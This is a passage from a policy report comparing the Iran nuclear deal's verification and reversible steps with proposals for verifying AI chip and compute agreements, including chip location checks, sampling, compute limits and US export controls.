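| Enrichment to 60% | 13 April 2021 | 17 April 2021 | 4 days |

Iran first broke a limit in the deal by about 1%. The IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* (2019) put Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 205.0 kg, just over the limit of 202.8 kg, which is the amount of uranium in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas. A week later, online monitors installed under the deal showed that Iran was enriching uranium above the 3.67% limit, and the IAEA reported this the same day.

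Iran could restart enrichment at Fordow in four days because the deal had left much of the equipment in place. According to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019), operators brought a cylinder of gas from Natanz on 6 November and connected it that day, ready to feed the two cascades that Iran had kept spinning. They began enriching on 9 November, breaching a 15-year ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves*.

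To undo its steps at the Natanz pilot plant, Iran had to reinstall pipework as well as centrifuges. The IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019) describes workers reinstalling the pipework for two cascades of 164 advanced centrifuges, which Iran had removed for Implementation Day. They had also started to return the centrifuges.

Iran gave four days' notice of its move to 20% enrichment, but the step took about a month if measured from the passage of the law behind it. Iran's letter, quoted in the IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021), cited an act of parliament. Parliament had passed that law in December 2020 after the killing of the country's top nuclear scientist, according to the Inquirer's *Iran tells IAEA it plans to enrich uranium to up to 20%*.

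The same caution applies to the 60% step, because Iran already had advanced centrifuges running at the pilot plant. The IAEA reported that inspectors saw operators preparing one arrangement of cascades on 14 April 2021 and found them using a different one three days later. The four days cover only the time Iran needed to reconfigure working machines, not the years it spent developing them.

### Passing a limit and rebuilding a programme

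Iran could break most of the limits within days but needed years to rebuild what it had given up. The Iran Primer judged that the breaches up to August 2019 were reversible and too small to change the breakout time much. By March 2020 the enriched uranium stock had reached 1,021 kg, but Iran was still running no more centrifuges than the deal allowed, according to MEES, an energy newsletter.

The IAEA reported that the first cascade of advanced centrifuges at the main Natanz plant began enriching on 14 November 2020, two and a half years after the US withdrawal. Until then, the plant had used only the 5,060 IR-1s that Iran was allowed.

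By June 2025 Iran had 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, according to the IAEA. That was slightly more centrifuges than it had before the deal, and many were of better types.

Iran took even longer to rebuild its uranium stock. Before the deal, the stock contained about 8.5 tonnes of uranium. The IAEA estimated that it passed that weight again only between February and May 2025, nearly six years after Iran broke the deal's 300 kg limit. By 13 June 2025 the stock was 9,874.9 kg.

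By then, however, the stock's weight was a poor measure of the danger, because it included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a level Iran had never reached before 2021. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, enriching to 60% removes about 988 atoms and leaves about 12, including the 7 atoms of uranium-235. Iran would have to remove only about four more to reach 90%.

Iran also sped up production in December 2024, when it began feeding two cascades at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. The IAEA found that this raised output there to more than 34 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month. That amount contains about 20 kg of uranium-235, nearly enough for one bomb.

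### What each side could take back

The next table sorts the steps each side took by how hard they were to undo. Several fit the middle group only loosely, because Iran could begin to reverse them within weeks but needed years to finish.

| Difficulty | Step | Given by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo | Concrete in the Arak core vessel | Iran | No working replacement by June 2025 |
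| Hard to undo | Export of nearly all enriched uranium | Iran | Iran needed nearly six years to replace the weight |
| Hard to undo | Frozen funds released and oil revenue earned | Other parties | Iran kept what it had received |
| Hard to undo | Natural uranium sent in exchange | Other parties | Iran kept it |
| Months or longer | Centrifuges and pipes put in storage | Iran | Reinstallation began within weeks, but the total recovered only years later |
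| Months or longer | Limit on the uranium stock | Iran | Passed after 54 days |
| Months or longer | Access to oil buyers, banks and investors | Other parties | Most buyers and investors left within about a year |
| A signature or order | Limits on enrichment level and on Fordow | Iran | Broken one to four days after notice |
| A signature or order | Additional Protocol and extra monitoring | Iran | Stopped on 23 February 2021 |
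| A signature or order | US waivers, executive orders and delistings | United States | Revoked or replaced in 2018 |
| A signature or order | EU sanctions relief | European Union | Reversed on 29 September 2025 |
| A notice and 30 days | End of the earlier UN resolutions | Security Council | Restored in September 2025, though Iran, Russia and China dispute it |
| Cannot be returned | Skill gained from centrifuge research | Kept by Iran | Grew during the deal and faster after 2019 |

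Both sides gave something in nearly every group, but they differed most in timing. The United States could withdraw the most valuable part of its sanctions relief within six months, with little harm to itself. Iran could break a limit just as quickly, but its early breaches did little harm to the other side. Iran could not respond with similar force until it began enriching uranium to 20% and then 60%, almost three years after the United States withdrew from the deal.

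### Did Iran trade permanent steps for temporary relief?

Hard-line critics in Iran warned in 2015 that the country was giving up physical assets in exchange for permissions that a later US president could cancel. Later events supported their warning about the permissions. Trump cancelled them without needing a vote in Congress, while the IAEA was still finding Iran in compliance.

It supports them less on the assets. Of Iran's main steps, only the destruction of the Arak vessel was strictly permanent, though Iran had bought spare tubes. In May 2025 Iran was still making low-enriched fuel for the redesigned reactor, so it had not treated the loss of the old design as worth reversing. Iran eventually replaced the exported uranium with material much closer to weapons grade.

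Some of the relief was also permanent, because no later U.S. president could take back the roughly $30 billion in frozen assets and oil receipts that Iran had recovered by February 2017, or what it earned from oil after that.

The complaint is fairer when it is about the future benefits. Iran completed its large steps before Implementation Day in return for many years of income from oil sales, investment and normal banking. It received a little over two years of that income. Losing the rest is a real grievance, even if Iran can eventually rebuild what it gave up.

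### Did Iran keep what it needed to rebuild?

Critics in the United States and Israel argued the opposite, that Iran had only put its programme in storage. By 2025 Iran had more centrifuges and more enriched uranium than before the deal, so their basic prediction was right.

They were less accurate about how Iran would do it. Much of the argument in 2015 was about the stored machines, especially the IR-1s. According to the IAEA, the main Natanz plant had 36 cascades of IR-1s in May 2025, only six more than the deal allowed. Each cascade has 164 or 174 machines, so Iran had added about 1,000 IR-1s to that plant, after removing 10,360 before Implementation Day. It may have used others as spares.

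Iran built most of its new capacity from better centrifuges. The same plant had 39 cascades of IR-2ms, or more than 6,000 centrifuges, although Iran had stored only 1,008 from there. It also had 23 cascades of IR-4s and three of IR-6s. Destroying the stored centrifuges in 2015 would therefore have slowed Iran somewhat, especially at first, but not stopped it. Iran's most important assets were its workshops, designs and trained engineers. The deal put the workshops under monitoring but did not close them.

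The critics' claim also leaves out why Iran rebuilt. It did so after the United States had withdrawn, so the record can't establish whether Iran would have used its retained capacity if the relief had continued. The deal did delay Iran's nuclear progress. Between Implementation Day and the end of 2020, Iran enriched no uranium to 20% at its declared plants, and inspectors monitored nearly all of the relevant equipment.

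### Knowledge that nobody can return

When Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021, its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said its measures were "fully reversible" if all the other parties complied. That was largely true of the material. Iran had diluted uranium gas enriched to nearly 20% in 2014 under the interim deal, and it could have removed centrifuges again.

Iran could not undo what its engineers had learned. FDD's *Iran Commits Multiple Violations of the Nuclear Deal, Several Non-Reversible* argued in November 2019 that Iran could not fully reverse some of its breaches. The case was much stronger by 2025, after Iran had run full cascades of IR-6 centrifuges for years, linked cascades in pairs to reach 60% enrichment, and tested several newer models, including the IR-7, IR-8 and IR-9. Even if Iran gave up all those centrifuges, it could build the next set faster.

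A new agreement that returned Iran to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride would give less warning time than the original did. The drafters would have to set lower limits to match it.

The inspectors also gained knowledge that Iran could not take back, such as how many rotor tubes it had and where its ore went. But this record loses value once inspectors stop updating it, while an engineer who has learned to run a cascade can still use that skill years later.

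### The lost record of centrifuge production

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the monitoring that only the JCPOA required. The IAEA lists what its inspectors could no longer check:

- production and stocks of centrifuge rotors and bellows
- centrifuges in storage
- uranium ore concentrate and heavy water
- mechanical tests of new centrifuges
- enriched uranium still inside the cascades, which they had to estimate from then on

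The older safeguards agreement still applied, so inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants and measuring the product. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment installed for the JCPOA.

The IAEA concluded that it had lost, and could not restore, "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore. Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record of where something has been since inspectors last verified it. Returning inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but without a record of how many Iran made, they cannot tell whether they have seen them all.

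The gap matters more because of the 60% uranium. In 2025 Iran used no more than 350 IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, less than 2% of all the centrifuges it had installed, to enrich uranium from 20% to 60%. Enriching it from 60% to 90% takes less work, so a small hidden plant could be enough, whereas in 2015 a secret plant would have needed thousands of centrifuges.

### The strikes of June 2025

IAEA inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined later, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

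The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and left the IAEA without a reliable account of the country's uranium. On the first day of the attacks, foreign minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Director General Rafael Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material. The IAEA has never been able to establish whether Iran moved its 60% enriched uranium, or how much of it.

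Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on a process for resuming inspections, but Iran took no steps to carry it out. On 20 November the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full compliance, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. In *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Davenport (2025) thought that the stock of uranium enriched to 60% and some centrifuges had probably survived the strikes.

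### What could still be known in late 2026

| Subject | Last verified | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge production | February 2021 | Record permanently lost |
| Installed centrifuges | 27 May to 11 June 2025 | Satellite images show heavy damage, but the number of surviving machines is unknown |
| Enriched uranium | 17 May 2025, with an estimate for 13 June | Amount and location unknown |
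| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Location and contents unknown |
| Bushehr power reactor | September 2026 | Inspected |

Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location was still unknown.

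By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some of the 13 facilities unaffected by the attacks but to none of the seven affected, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that, without declarations and access, the agency could not conclude that no material had been diverted. A month later it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium stock, as quoted in Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

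The 440.9 kg figure is therefore an estimate for one day in June 2025. The current amount could be smaller if the strikes destroyed some of the material, or larger if Iran has enriched more at an uninspected site. Iran had claimed that the strikes destroyed all of it, but in the 2026 memorandum it promised to dilute the material, which Steptoe read as a tacit admission that some remained.

In November 2026 Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also promised to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed. The IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures" and said it could restart inspections at short notice. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched material, so it had missed about 17.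 On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Inspectors could account for part of Iran's uranium stock if Iran let them in. They could weigh the surviving cylinders, measure the enrichment of the uranium inside, and compare the results with the records up to June 2025. Former officials who had worked on the Iran talks expected verification to be a "heavy slog", Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks Will Be A 'Heavy Slog'*.

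Bomb damage makes the accounting harder, because Iran could attribute any shortfall to cylinders buried or burst at Fordow or Isfahan, and inspectors might be unable to disprove it. If they found nine-tenths of the 60% uranium, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, enough for one bomb.

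## What could be verified about AI chips before benefits are released

Inspectors could certify most of Iran's first steps by counting, weighing or looking at the results. An agreement on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, would need steps that inspectors could confirm just as firmly. Governments have not made such an agreement, so the evidence comes from researchers' proposals, a few prototypes and the enforcement of US export controls on AI chips.

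Most proposals aim to limit large training runs, the long computations that produce new models, and treat the size of a run as a rough measure of its risk. Before receiving a benefit, a government might have to:

- declare its AI chips, with their serial numbers and locations
- move them to sites that inspectors monitor
- disable some of them or put them in storage
- show that no training run above an agreed limit is under way

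Inspectors with access to the sites could confirm where declared chips are and whether they are switched off. They cannot yet prove what running chips are computing if a government is determined to deceive them, and they have no dependable way to find small groups of undeclared chips.

### Which methods exist

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, which need little preparation, are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

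*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise concluded that inspections could start immediately but most other approaches needed years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) covers much the same methods, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compared eight proposals.

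| Method | What it could show | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking serial numbers on site | Declared chips are where the owner says | In use for US export controls |
| Cameras and seals | Chips have not left a site or storeroom | In use for nuclear material |
| Timing a chip's replies to a server | Its rough location | Early commercial use |
| Built-in security features | The chip's identity, and perhaps its activity | Some in use, but not secure enough against a state |
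| Recalling randomly chosen chips | They are still in the country | Proposal |
| Power sensors and network taps | Whether activity matches the owner's records | Proposal |
| Rerunning part of the recorded work | Whether the records are true | Proposal |
| Restricting connections between groups of chips | The groups cannot efficiently train one model together | Proposal using mostly existing technology |

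*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive. Gathering chips into monitored sites would reduce the work and, as a last resort if other checks failed, allow someone to cut the power to every chip in the building. However, Koopmanschap and Barten found that only one of the eight proposals, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others, called for this.

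Location checks made the most practical progress in 2026. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a stored secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is probably no more than about 100 km away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the owner could have sent it by a roundabout route.

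On 30 November the chip designer NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use its location tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same article reports that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best and that the signed replies work only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

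The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March its US trade association called the tracking rules in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told a congressman that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, rates timed replies backed by physical inspections as the most robust and feasible option, but warns of significant shortcomings.

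Location tracking accurate to 20 miles can suggest that a chip has left the country, but it cannot show which building the chip is in. It also fails for stored chips, which have no power or network connection. Inspectors would have to seal those chips and monitor them with cameras, as the IAEA did with Iran's surplus centrifuges.

### Checking a declaration by sampling

Suppose a government declares 200,000 chips but 2,000 of them, or 1%, are missing. Inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Each has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors will therefore find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

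The sample they need depends mainly on the share of chips that is missing:

| Missing chips out of 200,000 | Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | about 60 |
| 2,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 200 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.01% | about 28,000 |

The same 300 checks would be enough to detect a 1% gap among 2 million chips, but that gap would be 20,000 chips, enough for a large data centre. The drafters should therefore first decide how many missing chips would matter, then calculate the sample size from that number.

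Inspectors also have to allow for mismatches that arise when owners replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of failures. At that rate, the owners of 200,000 chips would replace about 900 a year, or roughly 220 in the 90 days that separated the JCPOA's Adoption Day from Implementation Day. If nobody updated the list of chips during that time, a sample of 300 would have about a 28% chance of containing at least one mismatch, even if nobody had hidden a chip. Owners should therefore log each replacement and keep the failed chip for inspection.

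If one chip in a sample of 300 is missing, inspectors should count more chips before anyone withholds a benefit, because that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anywhere from about 20 to 3,700 missing chips overall.

The calculation also holds only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, in which non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial-number stickers replaced equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against replicas by switching on the sampled chips and checking the secret keys inside them.

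An owner might also move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors could make this much harder by visiting all the sites on the same day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. For a treaty, the parties could use an office of the inspecting body instead.

### Chips that nobody declared

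Now suppose the government has 250,000 chips but declares only 200,000, all of which are in place. The inspectors would find every chip in their sample. Even checking all 200,000 would not reveal the other 50,000, because they are not on the list.

The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq before 1991. Its inspectors checked declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in adjacent buildings (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

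A large number of AI chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but that about a million would still be unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had identified the data centres that house 15% of the total.

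Whether satellites can find a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 chip:

- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building.
- A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.
- A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

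In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A government could also make its sites harder to find by disguising them, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites containing 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

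A government hiding 50,000 chips could put them in one 50-megawatt building and risk discovery, or spread them over 50 ordinary-looking sites. Spreading them out makes training less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart warn that improved methods could let sites with about 5,000 chips each work together on a large training run.

For this reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory these chips need. If inspectors could follow every new chip from these factories to a monitored site, the undeclared stock would stop growing. Chips sold before the agreement would remain a problem, so the opening declaration would be the most important and the hardest to check.

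### Showing that no large training run is under way

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long groups of chips would take to reach some of these limits, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice.

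| Limit (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A limit of 10²⁷ would restrict only enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. At 10²⁴, a site too small for satellites to identify reliably could break the limit in a month.

The owner of a declared site could keep records of all computing work to show that too little chip time was left for a forbidden run, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Under the assumption in the table, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million of these, so the owner must prove that permitted work used at least 14.7 million, or 68% of the total. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, the owner must account for about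 97%.

The parties would also have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across sites. Ten such sites, each with 90% of its chip-hours explained, would together have 21.6 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for three runs of 10²⁵ operations if chips at different sites could work on the same run.

Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could verify these records if a state wanted to deceive them. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the recorded work, but that would require a data centre that both sides trusted with secret code and data. Power readings show that chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the readings can reliably distinguish forbidden training from permitted work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users might disguise a forbidden workload so that software misclassifies it.

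*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, so that inspectors could check the owner's account against the record. The proposal does not cover finding undeclared chips.

A simpler approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but not the code. The welded pipes at Iran's Natanz pilot plant were a similar physical restriction.

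This is the most promising proposal for an early step because inspectors could check a physical arrangement instead of interpreting a computation. Its value still depends on the limit on operations. At the speed assumed above, a single group of 128 chips would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴.

### Chips compared with centrifuges and uranium

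| | Centrifuges and uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civilian use | Reactor fuel and isotopes, at a small number of sites | Everyday business computing, at thousands of sites |
| Ease of moving | Iran had to reconnect pipes before it could reuse a centrifuge | An owner can send a chip by courier and install it in another server |
| Replacement rate | IR-1 centrifuges break down often | About 0.45% a year in one group of chips |
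| Material signatures | Tiny particles can reveal past work | No known equivalent |
| Secrecy of the work | Inspectors can weigh uranium without learning how a centrifuge works | Inspectors may need access to secret code, data or models |
| Efficiency gains | The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little | Developers need less compute each year for the same result |

Chips are easier to check than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can count them individually, whereas they could only estimate the uranium stuck in Iran's pipes. Inspectors can also confirm the identity of newer chips using a built-in key.

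The low failure rate helps anyone hiding chips. A secret plant full of IR-1 centrifuges would need a steady supply of new rotors, which inspectors might trace. If 0.45% of chips failed each year, about 48,000 of 50,000 hidden chips would still work after ten years. However, more might fail as they aged, and newer chips would be much faster.

The lack of material traces matters most when inspectors try to verify past computing. At Turquzabad, uranium particles remained after Iran had moved the material elsewhere. A running data centre gives off heat and draws power, but once the owner has removed the chips, inspectors can learn little from the empty building about what the chips computed.

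Efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute limit over time. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁴, which 1,000 H100s could supply in about 36 days. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly to keep the same protection, and each reduction would extend it to smaller, harder-to-find sites. A limit on the number of chips would weaken even faster, because newer chips also do more work. The JCPOA avoided a similar problem by specifying which centrifuge models Iran could use.

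### Can preparation close the gap?

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those arms control had already managed. The argument covers training on large numbers of specialised chips and relies on verification features built into the chips. As preparation, Baker called for engineers to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and for governments to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

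Nuclear inspections offer good precedents for verifying AI chips. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and inspectors later counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. The IAEA began with research reactors, then covered all declared nuclear facilities, and gained stronger powers to look for undeclared ones after it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

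Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. But weaker, earlier systems missed serious violations, and an AI treaty would probably start with a weak system. Baker acknowledged that governments might also be slower to accept intrusive inspections for AI because they give its risks a lower priority than nuclear risks.

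The bigger objection is that much of the preparation remains undone. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed basic unsolved problems, including how to build tamper-proof enclosures and how to tell from network traffic whether chips ran only the declared work. The argument also depends on large training runs continuing to need thousands of specialised chips. Efficiency gains and better distributed training could change that.

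Baker makes a convincing case that inspectors could count declared chips, which is in some ways easier than measuring uranium. The case is much weaker for confirming what the chips compute, and nuclear inspectors never had to solve a comparable problem. Finding hidden chips would probably require help from intelligence agencies, as finding secret nuclear sites often has.

The limited system that Baker recommended has begun to appear in US export enforcement, but other governments would have little reason to trust it. NVIDIA built its tool so that customers could prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. CSET recommends that a certified third party run such a system to avoid conflicts of interest, even when it serves only American regulators. Treaty parties would need an inspecting body they all accepted, and there is not yet an equivalent of the IAEA for chips.

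## Designing a staged release of benefits in an AI compute agreement

An AI compute agreement needs inspectors who can confirm a government's chip declaration, a benefit that the government wants, and someone who can withhold that benefit until the inspectors report. Iran wanted to sell oil and regain access to banking. A government that accepts limits on its AI chips would probably want more computing power for permitted uses, and private companies supply most of that power.

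### What a government could hold back

| Benefit | Who controls it | Can they take it back? | Who delivers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The US government, through export licences | They can stop future shipments but not easily recall chips | Chip designers and server makers |
| Cloud access (renting chips remotely) | Cloud companies and, since November 2026, partly the US government | Yes, by closing the account | Cloud companies |
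| Access to AI models | The developer | Yes, unless the customer has its own copy | AI companies |
| Shared research | Governments, universities and companies | Only future cooperation | Researchers |
| Investment in data centres | Investors, and governments that approve projects | Before construction, but hardly afterwards | Mostly private companies |

Chips are probably the most valuable benefit. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic decides for itself who may use its models, and in September 2025 it barred companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in restricted regions such as China. A government that promised access to models would therefore have to persuade or compel the developer.

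Washington has only recently been able to withhold cloud access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, had advised since 2009 that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was bringing remote access into line with its controls on shipments.

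Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre giving Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. About 570 chips would reach that threshold if each were rated at 21,000, the ceiling for chips that exporters may apply to sell to China.

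Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions. Companies evidently acted before the deadline, since the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Conditions on chip exports today

The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports, though mostly to prevent smuggling and misuse, not to limit AI development.

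Under a preliminary deal, the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, TechInformed reported. Washington issued the first licences in October 2025, after the Emirates made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The licences covered chips for American customers such as Oracle to use in the Emirates, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The Emirati government therefore received its first benefit through foreign companies, in return for planned investment rather than a verified safety step.

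On 19 November 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 chips each for two Gulf companies, G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them, so outsiders could not tell what either company had to do before its first shipment. Officials were still discussing the requirements with the companies.

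BIS set clearer terms in October 2024 for its data centre validated end user programme, which lets approved operators receive chips without a separate licence for each export (Federal Register, 2024). The host government must first give the US government assurances about safe and secure use. The operator must allow on-site reviews by US officials and must report every six months on its chips, how it uses them, and its customers. It may move the chips only to other sites that BIS has approved.

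BIS can suspend or revoke an approval "entirely or in part", so it can match the penalty to the breach. But the US government both grants the benefit and judges compliance, which a rival would be unlikely to accept. The status may also not last. The chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix lost a similar status and received annual licences instead, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to a verification condition in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. It also limits total shipments to China to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.

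The laboratory confirms only that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. BIS relies mainly on the exporter's certification that the buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. An AI agreement would also need an independent check on the buyer's conduct.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not made location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America. In July, lawmakers moved it and two other chip measures towards the annual defence bill over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the package on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

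### Proposals for sharing benefits

International agencies already use benefits to attract members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security arrangements and found that the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy and the chemical weapons agency helps its members with peaceful chemistry. It suggests that an AI agreement could likewise share safe applications. This would give governments a reason to join, but the paper does not work out which benefit should follow which verified step.

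Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for large developers' models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. A company would have to pass a test before it could sell its model, much as Iran had to satisfy inspectors before it could sell its oil freely. But the company's own government would grant permission, so the plan does not settle what one country could offer another.

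The main proposals of late 2026 leave the same gap, as far as their published outlines show:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in June that transparency laws and chip export controls were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next.
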